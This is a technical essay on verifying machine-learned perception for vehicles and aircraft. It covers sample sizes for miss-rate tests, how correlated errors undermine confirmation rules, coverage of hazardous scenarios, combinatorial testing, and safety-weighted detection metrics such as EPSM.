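A test gives only an estimate of the miss rate, so the developer needs enough images to be reasonably sure that a measured 0.1 does not hide a true rate above 0.124. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of n independent samples strays from the true value by more than a tolerance ε:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable chance of being misled, δ, and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Pai sets δ to 10⁻³ and ε to half the margin, 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012, which requires at least 26,393 images.

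Pai sets δ, the chance that the test gives a misleading answer about the network, to roughly the size of the safety target, which is how often the alert may fail. These are different quantities, so an assessor could reasonably want a δ of 10⁻³ for a lax target or settle for 5% for a strict one.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it is safe but requires more samples than necessary. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer. For a miss rate near 0.1 and the same δ and ε, the approximation needs about 6,800 samples. The number of samples also grows with the square of the precision. If the developer could only get the miss rate down to 0.118, a quarter of the margin would remain, and the number of samples required by Hoeffding's inequality would rise sixteenfold to about 422,000.

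The samples must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with video. A team that films 2,200 approaches to a sign and takes 12 images from each has 26,400 images, which would be just enough if they were independent. But the images from one approach show the same sign in the same light within little more than a second. If the network's outputs within an approach nearly always agree, the team has closer to 2,200 independent samples and would need about twelve times as many approaches.

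### When the misses come together

The same problem affects the confirmation rule, with worse consequences. The rule relies on misses being independent, which makes seven misses out of twelve very unlikely. But if snow covers half the sign, it does so in all twelve images, so seven misses are no longer unlikely.

Suppose instead that 1% of encounters are hard, with a miss rate of 0.6 per image, and the other 99% have a miss rate of 0.095. The average is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.095, which is still 0.1, so the network meets the requirement. Within each encounter, the misses are still independent.

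| Encounters | Share | Miss rate per image | Failure to confirm | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.095 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hard | 1% | 0.6 | 0.67 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |
| All | 100% | 0.1 | | 6.7 × 10⁻³ |

The system now fails to confirm about one sign in 150 instead of one in 20,000. This rate is 33 times the budget, and nearly all the failures come from the 1% of encounters that are hard. A recall test on a random sample of images would not reveal the problem.

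This is because the failure probability rises steeply with the miss rate. Doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the probability of failing to confirm by almost 80. A few hard encounters therefore add far more failures than slightly better performance in the rest can remove. If the system misses 10% of images in ordinary encounters, it can stay within the budget only if no more than about one encounter in 4,400 is as hard as those in the table.

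The hard encounters may also be the ones where the alert matters most. The minor classification depends on the pilot seeing the sign, but a snow-covered sign is harder for the pilot to see too.

### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

The camera produces a correlated series of images, so the network's outputs are correlated too. Pai acknowledges that the binomial model's condition of independent trials is therefore not met.

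The defence is that the model only *specifies* the requirements. The developer must verify that a real network meets them using realistic, dependent data, without relying on the binomial formula again. Pai's list of requirements includes the original budget, a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The network in the table would pass the per-image requirement, but tests on whole encounters would show that it exceeds this budget.

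This defence works for the full list but not for the per-image requirement alone, the one that a network's developer is most likely to receive, perhaps as a single line in a supplier's contract. A report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops machine-learned vision for aircraft, has a wider version of the same difficulty. It restricts the learned component to single images and leaves anything that depends on time to conventional tracking and filtering. This is good engineering because it keeps the hard-to-assess part small. But the guarantees for the learned part assume independently sampled data, so they cannot by themselves cover a rule that combines twelve consecutive images.

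### Whether the requirements are worst-case

Pai also makes the stronger claim that the derived requirements are the minimum required, "being the tolerable worst-case". Pai argues that a network's behaviour must lie between always right and always wrong, and that random errors fall between these extremes. Since the requirements meet the budget when errors are random, the argument continues, any network verified against them will also meet it.

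The first part is true, but it does not make random errors a worst case. A network with the same average miss rate can do much worse, as the 1% of hard encounters showed. A miss rate of 0.1 gives an average of 1.2 misses per encounter, and each failure to confirm requires at least seven misses, so at most 1.2 / 7, or 17%, of encounters can fail. This worst case occurs when every failed encounter has exactly seven misses and the others have none.

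Running that calculation backwards gives a true worst-case requirement. To keep failures below 2 × 10⁻⁴ however the misses cluster, the miss rate per image would have to be at most 7 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ / 12, or about 0.00012. That is about 850 times stricter than Pai's requirement and probably unachievable for a camera network in all weather.

The system can also meet its budget with a miss rate above 0.1. A network that missed the sign in every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, five times the permitted value, but would still detect each sign in six of twelve images, which is enough to confirm it. Real networks don't miss signs in such a regular pattern, but the example shows that meeting the target for the average miss rate per image is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for the system to meet its budget.

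Pai also uses "worst-case" in a more modest and more defensible sense. The system has a single channel, with one camera and one network, so each part needs a stricter budget than it would with a backup. The budget is conservative with respect to that choice of architecture, but this is unrelated to how errors cluster within the channel.

The 0.1 figure is best used as an early design target. The binomial model shows with little effort that a network that misses 30% of images is not worth testing further. The developer then needs a second requirement that limits how errors cluster, such as a maximum share of encounters with a miss rate above 0.3. EASA's route allows for such a requirement. EASA warns that its error bounds are averages, and its search for regions with unusually high error could find the snow-covered signs if the test data include any.

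The developer can also skip the model and test the budget directly. If the system confirms the sign in 15,000 independent encounters without a single failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁴. With the δ of 10⁻³ that Pai uses, the test needs about 34,500 encounters. Both numbers are similar to the 26,393 images of the Hoeffding calculation, and the direct test makes no assumption about the images within an encounter. The drawback for the developer is that a system with a true failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowed value, would fail the 15,000-encounter test slightly more than half the time.

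### Signs of a bad allocation

False alarms are easy to leave out. In Pai's tree, the detector's budget covers both missed signs and false alarms, but the calculation gives all of it to missed signs. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to add false alarms later. If half the budget went to false alarms, the highest permissible miss rate would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111. The required rate of 0.1 would still be below that limit, but with less than half the margin.

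Leaving out false alarms also makes a low threshold look better than it is. Suppose the network reports a nonexistent sign in 2% of images, with errors again independent from image to image, and the aircraft taxis for ten minutes. At ten images a second, the network processes 6,000 images, or 500 separate groups of twelve.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate within the budget | Expected false confirmations per taxi |
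|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

A threshold of 5 makes the network developer's job much easier, but false confirmations alone then come to more than five times the whole budget, compared with about an eighth of it at a threshold of 6. These figures are optimistic too, because false detections cluster just as misses do. If something on a building looks like a "No Entry" sign in one image, it will probably look like one in all twelve. Pai rules this out by assuming that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for the sign.

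A second warning sign is a number whose unit changes partway down the tree. The aircraft's target starts as a rate per flight hour and is converted to a probability per flight, which is then divided between two signs to give 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this figure "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, while the binomial model calculates a probability per sign. All three units could be right only if the aircraft encountered exactly one sign per flight, but "per taxi operation" and "per sign" also agree if each flight has two taxi operations with one sign in each.

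The conversion matters because its result depends on how the airline uses the aircraft. For one-hour flights that also encounter two signs, the same steps give 10⁻³ per flight for the alert, 10⁻⁴ for the detector and 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign. A network with a 10% miss rate would then have no margin left, even with independent errors, although neither the network nor the airports had changed. It helps to write the unit beside every number in the tree and to check each AND gate, which may multiply one rate by any number of probabilities but never two rates with each other.

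The last step is to check that the budgets at the bottom of the tree can be tested. The sign detector's budget can be, because its failure is only a minor condition and a test programme could cover 15,000 encounters with enough effort. If the same detector could cause a hazardous failure and had a budget of 10⁻⁷ per sign, the direct test would need 30 million encounters without a failure, or 15 million flights at two signs per flight.

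An engineer can always appear to eliminate such a number by splitting it further, for instance by adding a confirmation rule and assuming that misses on different images are independent. If the rule requires detection in at least 6 of 12 images, a miss rate of about 0.04 per image would satisfy a budget of 10⁻⁷ on paper, and a few thousand images might seem enough to check that rate. But the calculation depends on independence, and the system would exceed the budget if even one encounter in a million were hard enough to make the detector miss most of the images.

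EASA's concept paper initially accepts learned components only below the two strictest levels of development assurance, which cover the most dangerous functions, citing limited experience and a lack of methods for showing compliance at those levels. Until such methods exist, an engineer has to change the design if a learned component's budget can't be verified by testing. In the taxiing example, a lower speed limit near restricted areas would give the network more time and the pilot more room. An airport map combined with satellite positioning could warn of a restricted area without detecting the sign.

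## Describing hazardous situations when many factors vary

In the taxiing example, snow on the sign alone pushed the detector over its budget. A car in traffic encounters dozens of such factors, and some are dangerous only in combination. To find the hard cases, engineers need to describe the hazard space, the set of combinations of conditions and system states in which harm can arise.

### Three meanings of "dimension"

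Engineers often call the space of hazardous situations high-dimensional. They may mean the raw inputs, the factors that describe a situation, or the kinds of harm, and each affects measurement differently.

A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million numbers. Dong and colleagues point out that inputs this large are a serious obstacle for methods that try to prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer. But larger images do not make an average miss rate harder to estimate, because 1,000 random images give the same precision whether each has a hundred pixels or a million.

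An engineer who wants the miss rate in each situation, rather than the average, has to account for factors such as weather, speed and road layout. Three factors with two values each give 2³ = 8 situations, which a team can test one by one. Twenty factors with five values each give 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, situations, and each additional one multiplies the total by five.

Testing for more kinds of harm adds much less work, because an assessor can check for pedestrian collisions, rear-end collisions and passenger injuries on the same drive. If ten kinds of harm have the same limit, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the system meets all ten, 99.5% confidence for each is enough, since the chances of error then add up to at most 5%. If no harm occurs during the test, this takes ln 200 / ln 20, or about 1.8, times as much driving as testing for one kind of harm at 95% confidence.

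### Why most cells stay empty

Each combination of factor values is a cell in a very large table. A fleet that drives 10 million hours a year and meets a new situation every ten seconds records 3.6 billion situations a year. Even if each fell into a different cell, the fleet would fill only one cell in 26,000. In practice it would fill fewer, because most situations fall into a few common cells.

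Some empty cells don't matter because their conditions never occur together, such as snow at 35 °C. Others matter a great deal even when their conditions are rare. If a car always crashes in a situation that accounts for one in a million of those it encounters, it crashes about once every 2,800 hours, but a random test set of 100,000 situations has only about a 10% chance of including that situation.

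Engineers can add rare situations to the test set, but they then have to weight the results by how often each situation occurs in use, as with the detector's day and night miss rates. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which two testers skip this weighting and measure accuracies of 94% and 86% for the same classifier because their test sets have opposite mixes of cat and dog pictures.

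For driving, the weights are hard to specify because a complete operational profile needs a probability for each of the 10¹⁴ cells. Wiesbrock instead specifies how often each value of each factor occurs, which takes only 100 numbers for 20 factors with five values each, and describes the dependencies between factors with simple functions. An algorithm then fills in the rest of the profile. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic train operation.

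The result is only as accurate as those functions. If 2% of driving is in fog and 5% is at dawn, treating the two as independent gives an estimate that 0.1% of driving is in fog at dawn. But if half of all fog driving happens at dawn, the true figure is 1%, ten times as high. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore treats the true profile as unknown and gives an interval, not a single number, for how far a test suite departs from it.

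### Scenario catalogues

A scenario catalogue replaces the table with a list of recognisable episodes, such as another car cutting in or a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. The National Academies committee considers this approach promising and wants the catalogue to cover the whole domain. The PEGASUS project developed a scenario-based method for automated driving because testing by distance alone was impractical, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

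Engineers test the system in each scenario category and multiply its failure rate by how often the category occurs. To estimate that frequency, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) propose counting occurrences in driving data collected under the same conditions as the operational design domain. They assume that every possible scenario fits into at least one category, and acknowledge that this may require many categories. A catch-all "other" category would satisfy the assumption, but engineers could not test it properly.

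ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. It aims to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The remaining risk from that set must meet the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), but does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

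Developers usually expand the catalogue as they discover new hazards. How well this works depends on how the risk is spread across hazards. Consider two cities where an automated car initially has one dangerous event every 10,000 hours, and developers permanently fix each hazard the first time it appears. In the first city, ten hazards each occur once in 100,000 hours. After a million hours, the developers have almost certainly found all ten, and the expected rate has fallen to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the second city, 10,000 hazards each occur once in 100 million hours. After a million hours, the developers have found only about a hundred of them, and the rate has fallen by 1%.

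*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that real roads may resemble the second city. Finding enough of the unknown hazards could then cost too much, even if the car handles every known one correctly.

### Covering pairs and triples of factors

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a small number, t, of factor values, rather than every full combination of all the factors. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a data set.

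Four factors with two possible values each have 16 combinations, but five tests are enough to cover every pair of values for any two factors. The arrangement below comes from NIST, the US standards laboratory, with driving conditions in place of the original zeros and ones.

| Test | Light | Weather | Road user | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Rain | Pedestrian | Straight |
| 2 | Day | Dry | Cyclist | Bend |
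| 3 | Night | Rain | Cyclist | Bend |
| 4 | Night | Dry | Pedestrian | Bend |
| 5 | Night | Dry | Cyclist | Straight |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, so the five tests cover all 24 pairs. For example, tests 1, 3 and 4 include rain with a pedestrian, night with rain, and night with a pedestrian. But the tests cover only 20 of the 32 triples, and none has a pedestrian at night in the rain. A detector that fails only on that combination would pass all five tests.

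The reduction in tests is much greater with more factors. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) describes a test generator whose test sets grow logarithmically with the number of factors. According to NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, 6,015 tests can cover every four-way combination of values for 20 factors with six values each. Covering every full combination would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ tests. The 6,015 tests would also be enough for the 20 factors above, which have five values each.

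The method assumes that failures depend on only a few factors at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) observed that if every fault can be triggered by at most n factors, testing all n-way combinations is effectively exhaustive, at least for variables with a few discrete values. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that in web-server software, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures, pairs caused another 30%, and three or fewer factors accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all failures involve at most six factors, but it doesn't guarantee that testing these combinations finds every defect.

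NIST's *Autonomous Systems* applies the same reasoning to cars. It describes a fatal crash involving four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. It also quotes a comparison by Klück and colleagues (2023), in which three-way tests of driving functions found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Search-based and random tests did not always do so.

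Most of the evidence for the few-factors rule comes from conventional software, where the right combination usually triggers the fault every time. Learned components often fail only some of the time. If a detector misses 30% of pedestrians at night in the rain, one test in those conditions has a 70% chance of missing the problem, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires nine tests. Continuous factors are also hard to represent, because a single value called "rain" includes both drizzle and a cloudburst.

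Researchers disagree about whether coverage predicts a learned model's errors. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports a correlation between coverage and test error on images of handwritten digits, contrary to an earlier claim by Li and colleagues that there is none for natural inputs. The result refutes their general claim, but digits on a plain background are weak evidence about traffic. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that uneven frequencies of combinations in the data could either raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always correct the effect.

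### Searching for the boundary between safe and hazardous conditions

A search algorithm can use the result of each simulation to choose the next one, and so concentrate on conditions where the system is close to failing. The search needs to vary the component's behaviour as well as the surroundings. Sharifi (2024) points out in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that a car that mistakes an animal on the road for a pedestrian and stops has made an error without causing a hazard.

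*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) introduced a search method called MLCSHE. The researchers tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They replaced the output of Pylot's obstacle detector with outputs chosen by the search, and counted a run as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.

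Seven numbers describe the scenario, including the road, weather, time of day and density of pedestrians. Another eleven describe each obstacle the detector supposedly sees: its type, when it appears and disappears, and its position in the image at the start and end. With up to two obstacles, the search has 7 + 2 × 11 = 29 dimensions.

MLCSHE splits one large search into two smaller ones by keeping a population of scenarios and a separate population of detector outputs. It pairs members of the two populations, simulates the pairs, and breeds new scenarios and outputs from the most promising ones.

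The boundary is probabilistic. Neighbouring points may have different outcomes because CARLA moves pedestrians at random and a slight change in a detector's output can change how the rest of the system reacts. MLCSHE therefore estimates the share of unsafe runs among similar pairs and looks for places where that share is close to 10%. To get a score, it calculates a confidence interval for the share and divides the interval's greatest distance from 10% by 0.9. A score of zero means exactly on the boundary.

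The researchers gave MLCSHE, a standard genetic algorithm and random search 1,300 simulations each and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of distinct boundary points each method found, using the loosest of three definitions of "distinct".

| Score must be below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
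| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The 0.10 row is the best evidence for MLCSHE. A point qualifies there only if its confidence interval lies between 1% and 19% unsafe, and MLCSHE found 2.5 times as many such points as the genetic algorithm. The 0.20 row is weaker evidence, though it looks more impressive, because with 95% confidence intervals a point with ten safe neighbours and no unsafe ones would count as lying near the boundary. At 0.03, the genetic algorithm did better because it explored a small region more thoroughly.

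Because the search generates synthetic detector outputs, its results remain useful after developers retrain the detector. They would probably not apply to a new planner, since the planner determines which detector errors lead to a near miss. A real detector might never produce some of the synthetic outputs. The evidence comes from one driving system, one simulator and one safety requirement in city driving, and the experiments took more than 75 days of computing.

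The search finds hazards without measuring how often the fleet will meet them, so the number of boundary points is not a probability of harm. Rare-event simulation is used to estimate that frequency. Sharifi notes that existing sampling methods of this kind vary the scenario but not the component's behaviour. Formal methods can prove that a system stays out of unsafe states, but they work only for certain kinds of network and may also rule out safe behaviour.

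### Learned descriptions with fewer dimensions

Engineers can train one network to compress each image into a few numbers and a second to rebuild the image from those numbers, instead of listing factors by hand. Similar images get similar numbers, so engineers can divide the range of possible numbers into regions, estimate how often each region occurs in use, and test the component there. Dong and colleagues similarly assess classifiers region by region, combining the operational profile with evidence of how often small changes to an input cause an error. They assume that inputs close enough together have the same correct label.

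The table is still large after compression. Ten numbers, each divided into five ranges, give about 9.8 million cells. Compression also has to preserve whatever matters for safety. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 pixels tall covers 0.05% of an 800 by 600 image, so a network trained to minimize the average error per pixel could leave the pedestrian out with almost no increase in that error. The compressed numbers may also have no obvious meaning, which would make them hard to use in operating rules. A dispatcher can keep cars in the depot when it rains, but can't apply a rule to do so when "the third number exceeds 0.7".

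### Several components in one system

Each additional component increases the number of cases to consider, because a hazard may require a particular pair of errors in a particular situation. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector can each report a pedestrian correctly, miss the pedestrian or report the wrong position. Together they have nine possible combinations of results, so 1,000 situations become 9,000 cases.

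The dangerous combination might be a wet road, a camera that places a pedestrian too far to the left and a lidar that misses the pedestrian. Separate tests of the camera and lidar could record each error many times without revealing that the two errors together cause a crash. The two sensors have nine possible combined results per image, so ten successive images allow 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results in each situation.

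Engineers can avoid much of this growth when each factor affects only some parts of the system. Suppose that, of the twenty factors with five values each, eight affect only the camera, seven only the lidar and five only the brakes. Engineers can then measure each part in its own table, with 5⁸ + 5⁷ + 5⁵ = 471,875 cells in total instead of about 10¹⁴. A factor that affects both sensors, such as fog, has to appear in both tables, and engineers must then combine the two error rates separately for each density of fog.

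A factor needs fewer tests if it makes things worse in one direction only. If a wetter road only lengthens the stopping distance, a car that stops in time on the wettest road will also stop in time on drier ones, so the drier roads don't need separate tests. This shortcut fails if reflections from the wet road also confuse the camera. A design limit can also eliminate some of the situations that need testing. If a shuttle cannot exceed 6 km/h, there is no need to test the effects of its detector errors at 50 km/h.

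### Factors that nobody listed

All these methods depend on factors that somebody listed, simulated or photographed. Finding 3-7 of the National Academies committee includes the assumption that the training data vary in every important way that new objects will. The committee suggests that developers could vary the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. A tanker with mirrored sides could be ordinary in all four respects and still cause the detector to make errors, without the car classifying it as new.

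The committee recommends that several teams write the requirements independently, and treats good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This is worth doing, but teams with similar training and experience may overlook the same factor.

A factor missing from the list can also make a listed factor look responsible for failures. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which heavy traffic seems to explain missed detections, but an unrecorded variable is responsible. If that variable were low sun during rush hour, tests in heavy traffic at noon would reveal no problem, but the car would still miss pedestrians on empty roads at sunset.

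The fleet's own records can indicate how much remains unseen. The Good-Turing estimate, as *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives it for this case, is:

P(next situation is of an unseen kind) ≈ kinds seen exactly once / situations observed

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity on the left the missing probability mass. The formula works because an observation is new relative to all the others only if its kind appears exactly once in the record. The share of such observations is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new.

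For example, if a fleet has recorded 10,000 situations and 50 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next situation is of an unseen kind is 50 / 10,000 = 0.5%. A car that meets one situation every ten seconds would then meet an unseen kind about every 33 minutes.

This estimate depends heavily on how the engineers sort situations. If they split "rain" into five intensities, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise, although the roads are the same. If they never record the sun's angle, a new situation with low sun will look like a familiar one. The observations must also be independent and come from the profile that the fleet will meet in future. If a log stores ten nearly identical clips of every episode, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Observations made only in summer are little help in predicting what the fleet will meet in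 winter.

An estimate as small as 10⁻⁷ also requires at least 10 million observations. And an unseen situation is not necessarily hazardous. If the car crashed in 1% of unseen situations, the fleet in the example would have 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ such crashes per situation. But the 1% is a guess, since nobody has observed the car in those situations.

### What a coverage figure supports

A coverage figure is the share of the listed combinations that a test set contains. If every test passed, the engineer also knows that no covered combination always causes a failure. The list of missing combinations is often the most useful result, because the team can use it to decide what data to collect next.

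*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the untested share of combinations to help estimate the remaining risk. But this share can differ greatly from the share of driving that involves an untested combination. Twenty factors with five values each form 4,750 pairs of values, so a test set that misses 48 pairs covers 99% of them. If one of the missing pairs is night with rain, and 4% of driving is at night in the rain, then at least 4% of driving involves an untested pair. If all 48 missing pairs involve hail, the share of driving affected could be tiny.

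Combined scores are even harder to interpret. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated driving tests, takes a weighted average of single-factor coverage and pair coverage, and somebody has to choose the weights. If a test set covers 100% of single factors and 80% of pairs, it scores 90% with equal weights and 96% if single factors have four times the weight of pairs.

To calculate risk, an engineer needs to know how often each situation occurs, how often the system fails in it and how severe the harm is. Coverage measures none of these. A team that can run 10,000 simulations might use 6,015 to cover all four-way combinations and draw the other 3,985 at random from the operational profile. The first group is better at exposing failures in unusual combinations, but only the second gives a failure rate. If all 3,985 runs pass, the team can be 95% confident that the system fails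 in fewer than about one in 1,300 situations.

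## Measuring a component by the errors that matter for safety

Engineers must decide which of a component's errors count as failures before they can calculate how often it fails in each situation. The standard scores for object detectors give a missed pedestrian 8 metres in front of the car the same weight as a missed van driving away behind it. Some researchers correct this by weighting each error by how dangerous it is. Others measure error rates separately in each kind of situation and weight them by how often the situation occurs.

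### Precision, recall and mean average precision

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with the correct box for that object. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union, divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and benchmarks often require at least 0.5 or 0.7. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

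Detectors also give each box a confidence value, and developers set the threshold this value must reach for the box to count. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of these areas over all classes.

Like the miss rate, these scores do not depend on distance, speed, how long an error lasts or how severe its result is. A detector that misses a pedestrian in ten scattered frames out of a hundred has the same 90% recall as one that misses ten frames in a row. If the detector runs at ten frames a second and the car travels at 10 metres per second, the car covers one metre during each scattered miss but 10 metres during the ten consecutive misses. The scores also stay the same if the car drives twice as fast,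 although its braking distance quadruples.

Errors in position raise a similar problem. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two wrong bounding boxes for a truck ahead that get the same score under the standard measures. One box places the truck farther away than it is, so a planner that relied on it might brake too late.

### A score that falls when a miss could cause a collision

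In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues describe a score from 0 to 1 that they first published in 2020. It starts from conventional measures of how many objects the system detects and how accurately it locates and tracks them. Three adjustments can then lower the score.

- **Distance.** Boxes for nearby objects have to fit more tightly than boxes for distant ones.
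- **Collision.** The evaluator predicts where everything will move during the time the car needs to stop, plus 10%. An undetected object is safety-critical if it would come too close, according to distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of careful driving. The score is then multiplied by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. Only the worst case in each frame counts.
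- **Time.** Detection delays of up to 0.1 seconds cost nothing. Beyond that, the score falls steadily and reaches zero when the delay equals the car's braking time.

Volk and colleagues demonstrate the score on a scene from KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives, after raising the recorded speeds so that a collision would follow. The system finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path, and the safety score is 0.

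They also compared three detectors on KITTI recordings and in simulated traffic:

| Detector | KITTI: mAP | KITTI: safety score | Motorway: recall | Motorway: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN scores well above YOLOv3 on mAP but slightly below it on the safety metric. On the simulated motorway, RRC detected the fewest objects but had the best safety score, because it detected more of the objects the car might hit. All three motorway safety scores fall in the lowest of the metric's five classes, which indicates a high risk of death.

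### EPSM: criticality multiplied by severity

The same research group at the University of Tübingen later simplified the object score and added lane detection in *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). *EPSM* drops the separate time adjustment because late detections and predicted collisions largely measure the same thing. It weights each object by its criticality (how necessary it is to detect the object) multiplied by the severity of a collision with it.

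For vehicles, criticality depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the paths of the car and the object meet:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.18 at three and 0.01 at four. The evaluator makes similar calculations for near misses and for vehicles behind the car, and uses the highest result. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so the evaluator assigns a criticality of 1 to any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres, the distance they could walk in four seconds.

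EPSM calculates severity from statistical models fitted to real accidents. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the model gives a 5% probability of death and an 80% probability of death or serious injury, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.64. At 70 km/h the probability of death is 47%, almost ten times as high, but the severity rises only to 0.79. The conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 removes most of the difference between the two collisions.

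EPSM combines the objects in a frame by giving the worst miss a weight of 16, the next worst a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1. If a car misses that pedestrian at 50 km/h and detects nine other objects of equal criticality, its object score is 1 − (16 × 0.64) / (16 + 4 + 8) = 0.63. With equal weights it would be 0.94. EPSM then combines the object score with a lane score so that the worse of the two mostly determines the result. Finally, it adjusts the result slightly up or down depending on whether a missed object is in the lane that the car has identified as its own.

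Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accidents. Mean recall was 0.95, but the mean object score was 0.70 and the mean final score was 0.55. In one scene, the system failed to detect a vehicle approaching from the left. As the two vehicles converged, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The researchers generated the misses with controllable statistical sensor models, so the results show how the score responds to dangerous misses, not how often real detectors make them.

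### How well the weights are justified

Volk and colleagues chose a factor of 0 for a probable death because it is unacceptable, and 0.9 for a harmless collision because it is still worse than no collision. They spaced the other two factors so that the score would not fall too fast to separate the classes. These choices are reasonable for a ranking, but when the score is averaged over a drive, ten frames with a harmless collision ahead lower it as much as one frame with a fatal collision ahead. EPSM's multipliers of 16 and 4 reflect the idea that one bad miss can outweigh many good detections, but that idea would support multipliers of 10 and 3 equally well.

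The verbal classes are no more reliable. A score of 0.55 is "good" on the 2020 scale and "bad" on EPSM's, although it means a low probability of minor injuries on both.

Other weighted scores have the same limitation. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) derives a weight for each object from its distance, path and time to collision, and states that the weights are not probabilities. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains how to calculate a safety-weighted recall from these weights. If three objects have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and the detector misses only the first, ordinary recall is 67% and weighted recall is 0.3 / 1.2 = 25%.

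The measures used to set the weights can also miss dangerous objects. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on simulated accidents. For pedestrians, time to collision identified only 3% of the critical cases, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, on which the 2020 score relies, identified 28%. A new measure based on where a pedestrian could walk identified 45%. No standard definition of criticality exists, so the researchers had to construct their own labels. One of their two labelling methods also uses the area that a pedestrian could reach, so the comparison probably favours the new measure.

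Time limits also exclude some dangerous misses. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates errors by the braking or swerving they make necessary. Many of the critical misses it identifies have a time to collision above three seconds, so established measures do not flag them. EPSM's time-to-collision formula would give the missed objects a criticality below 0.2.

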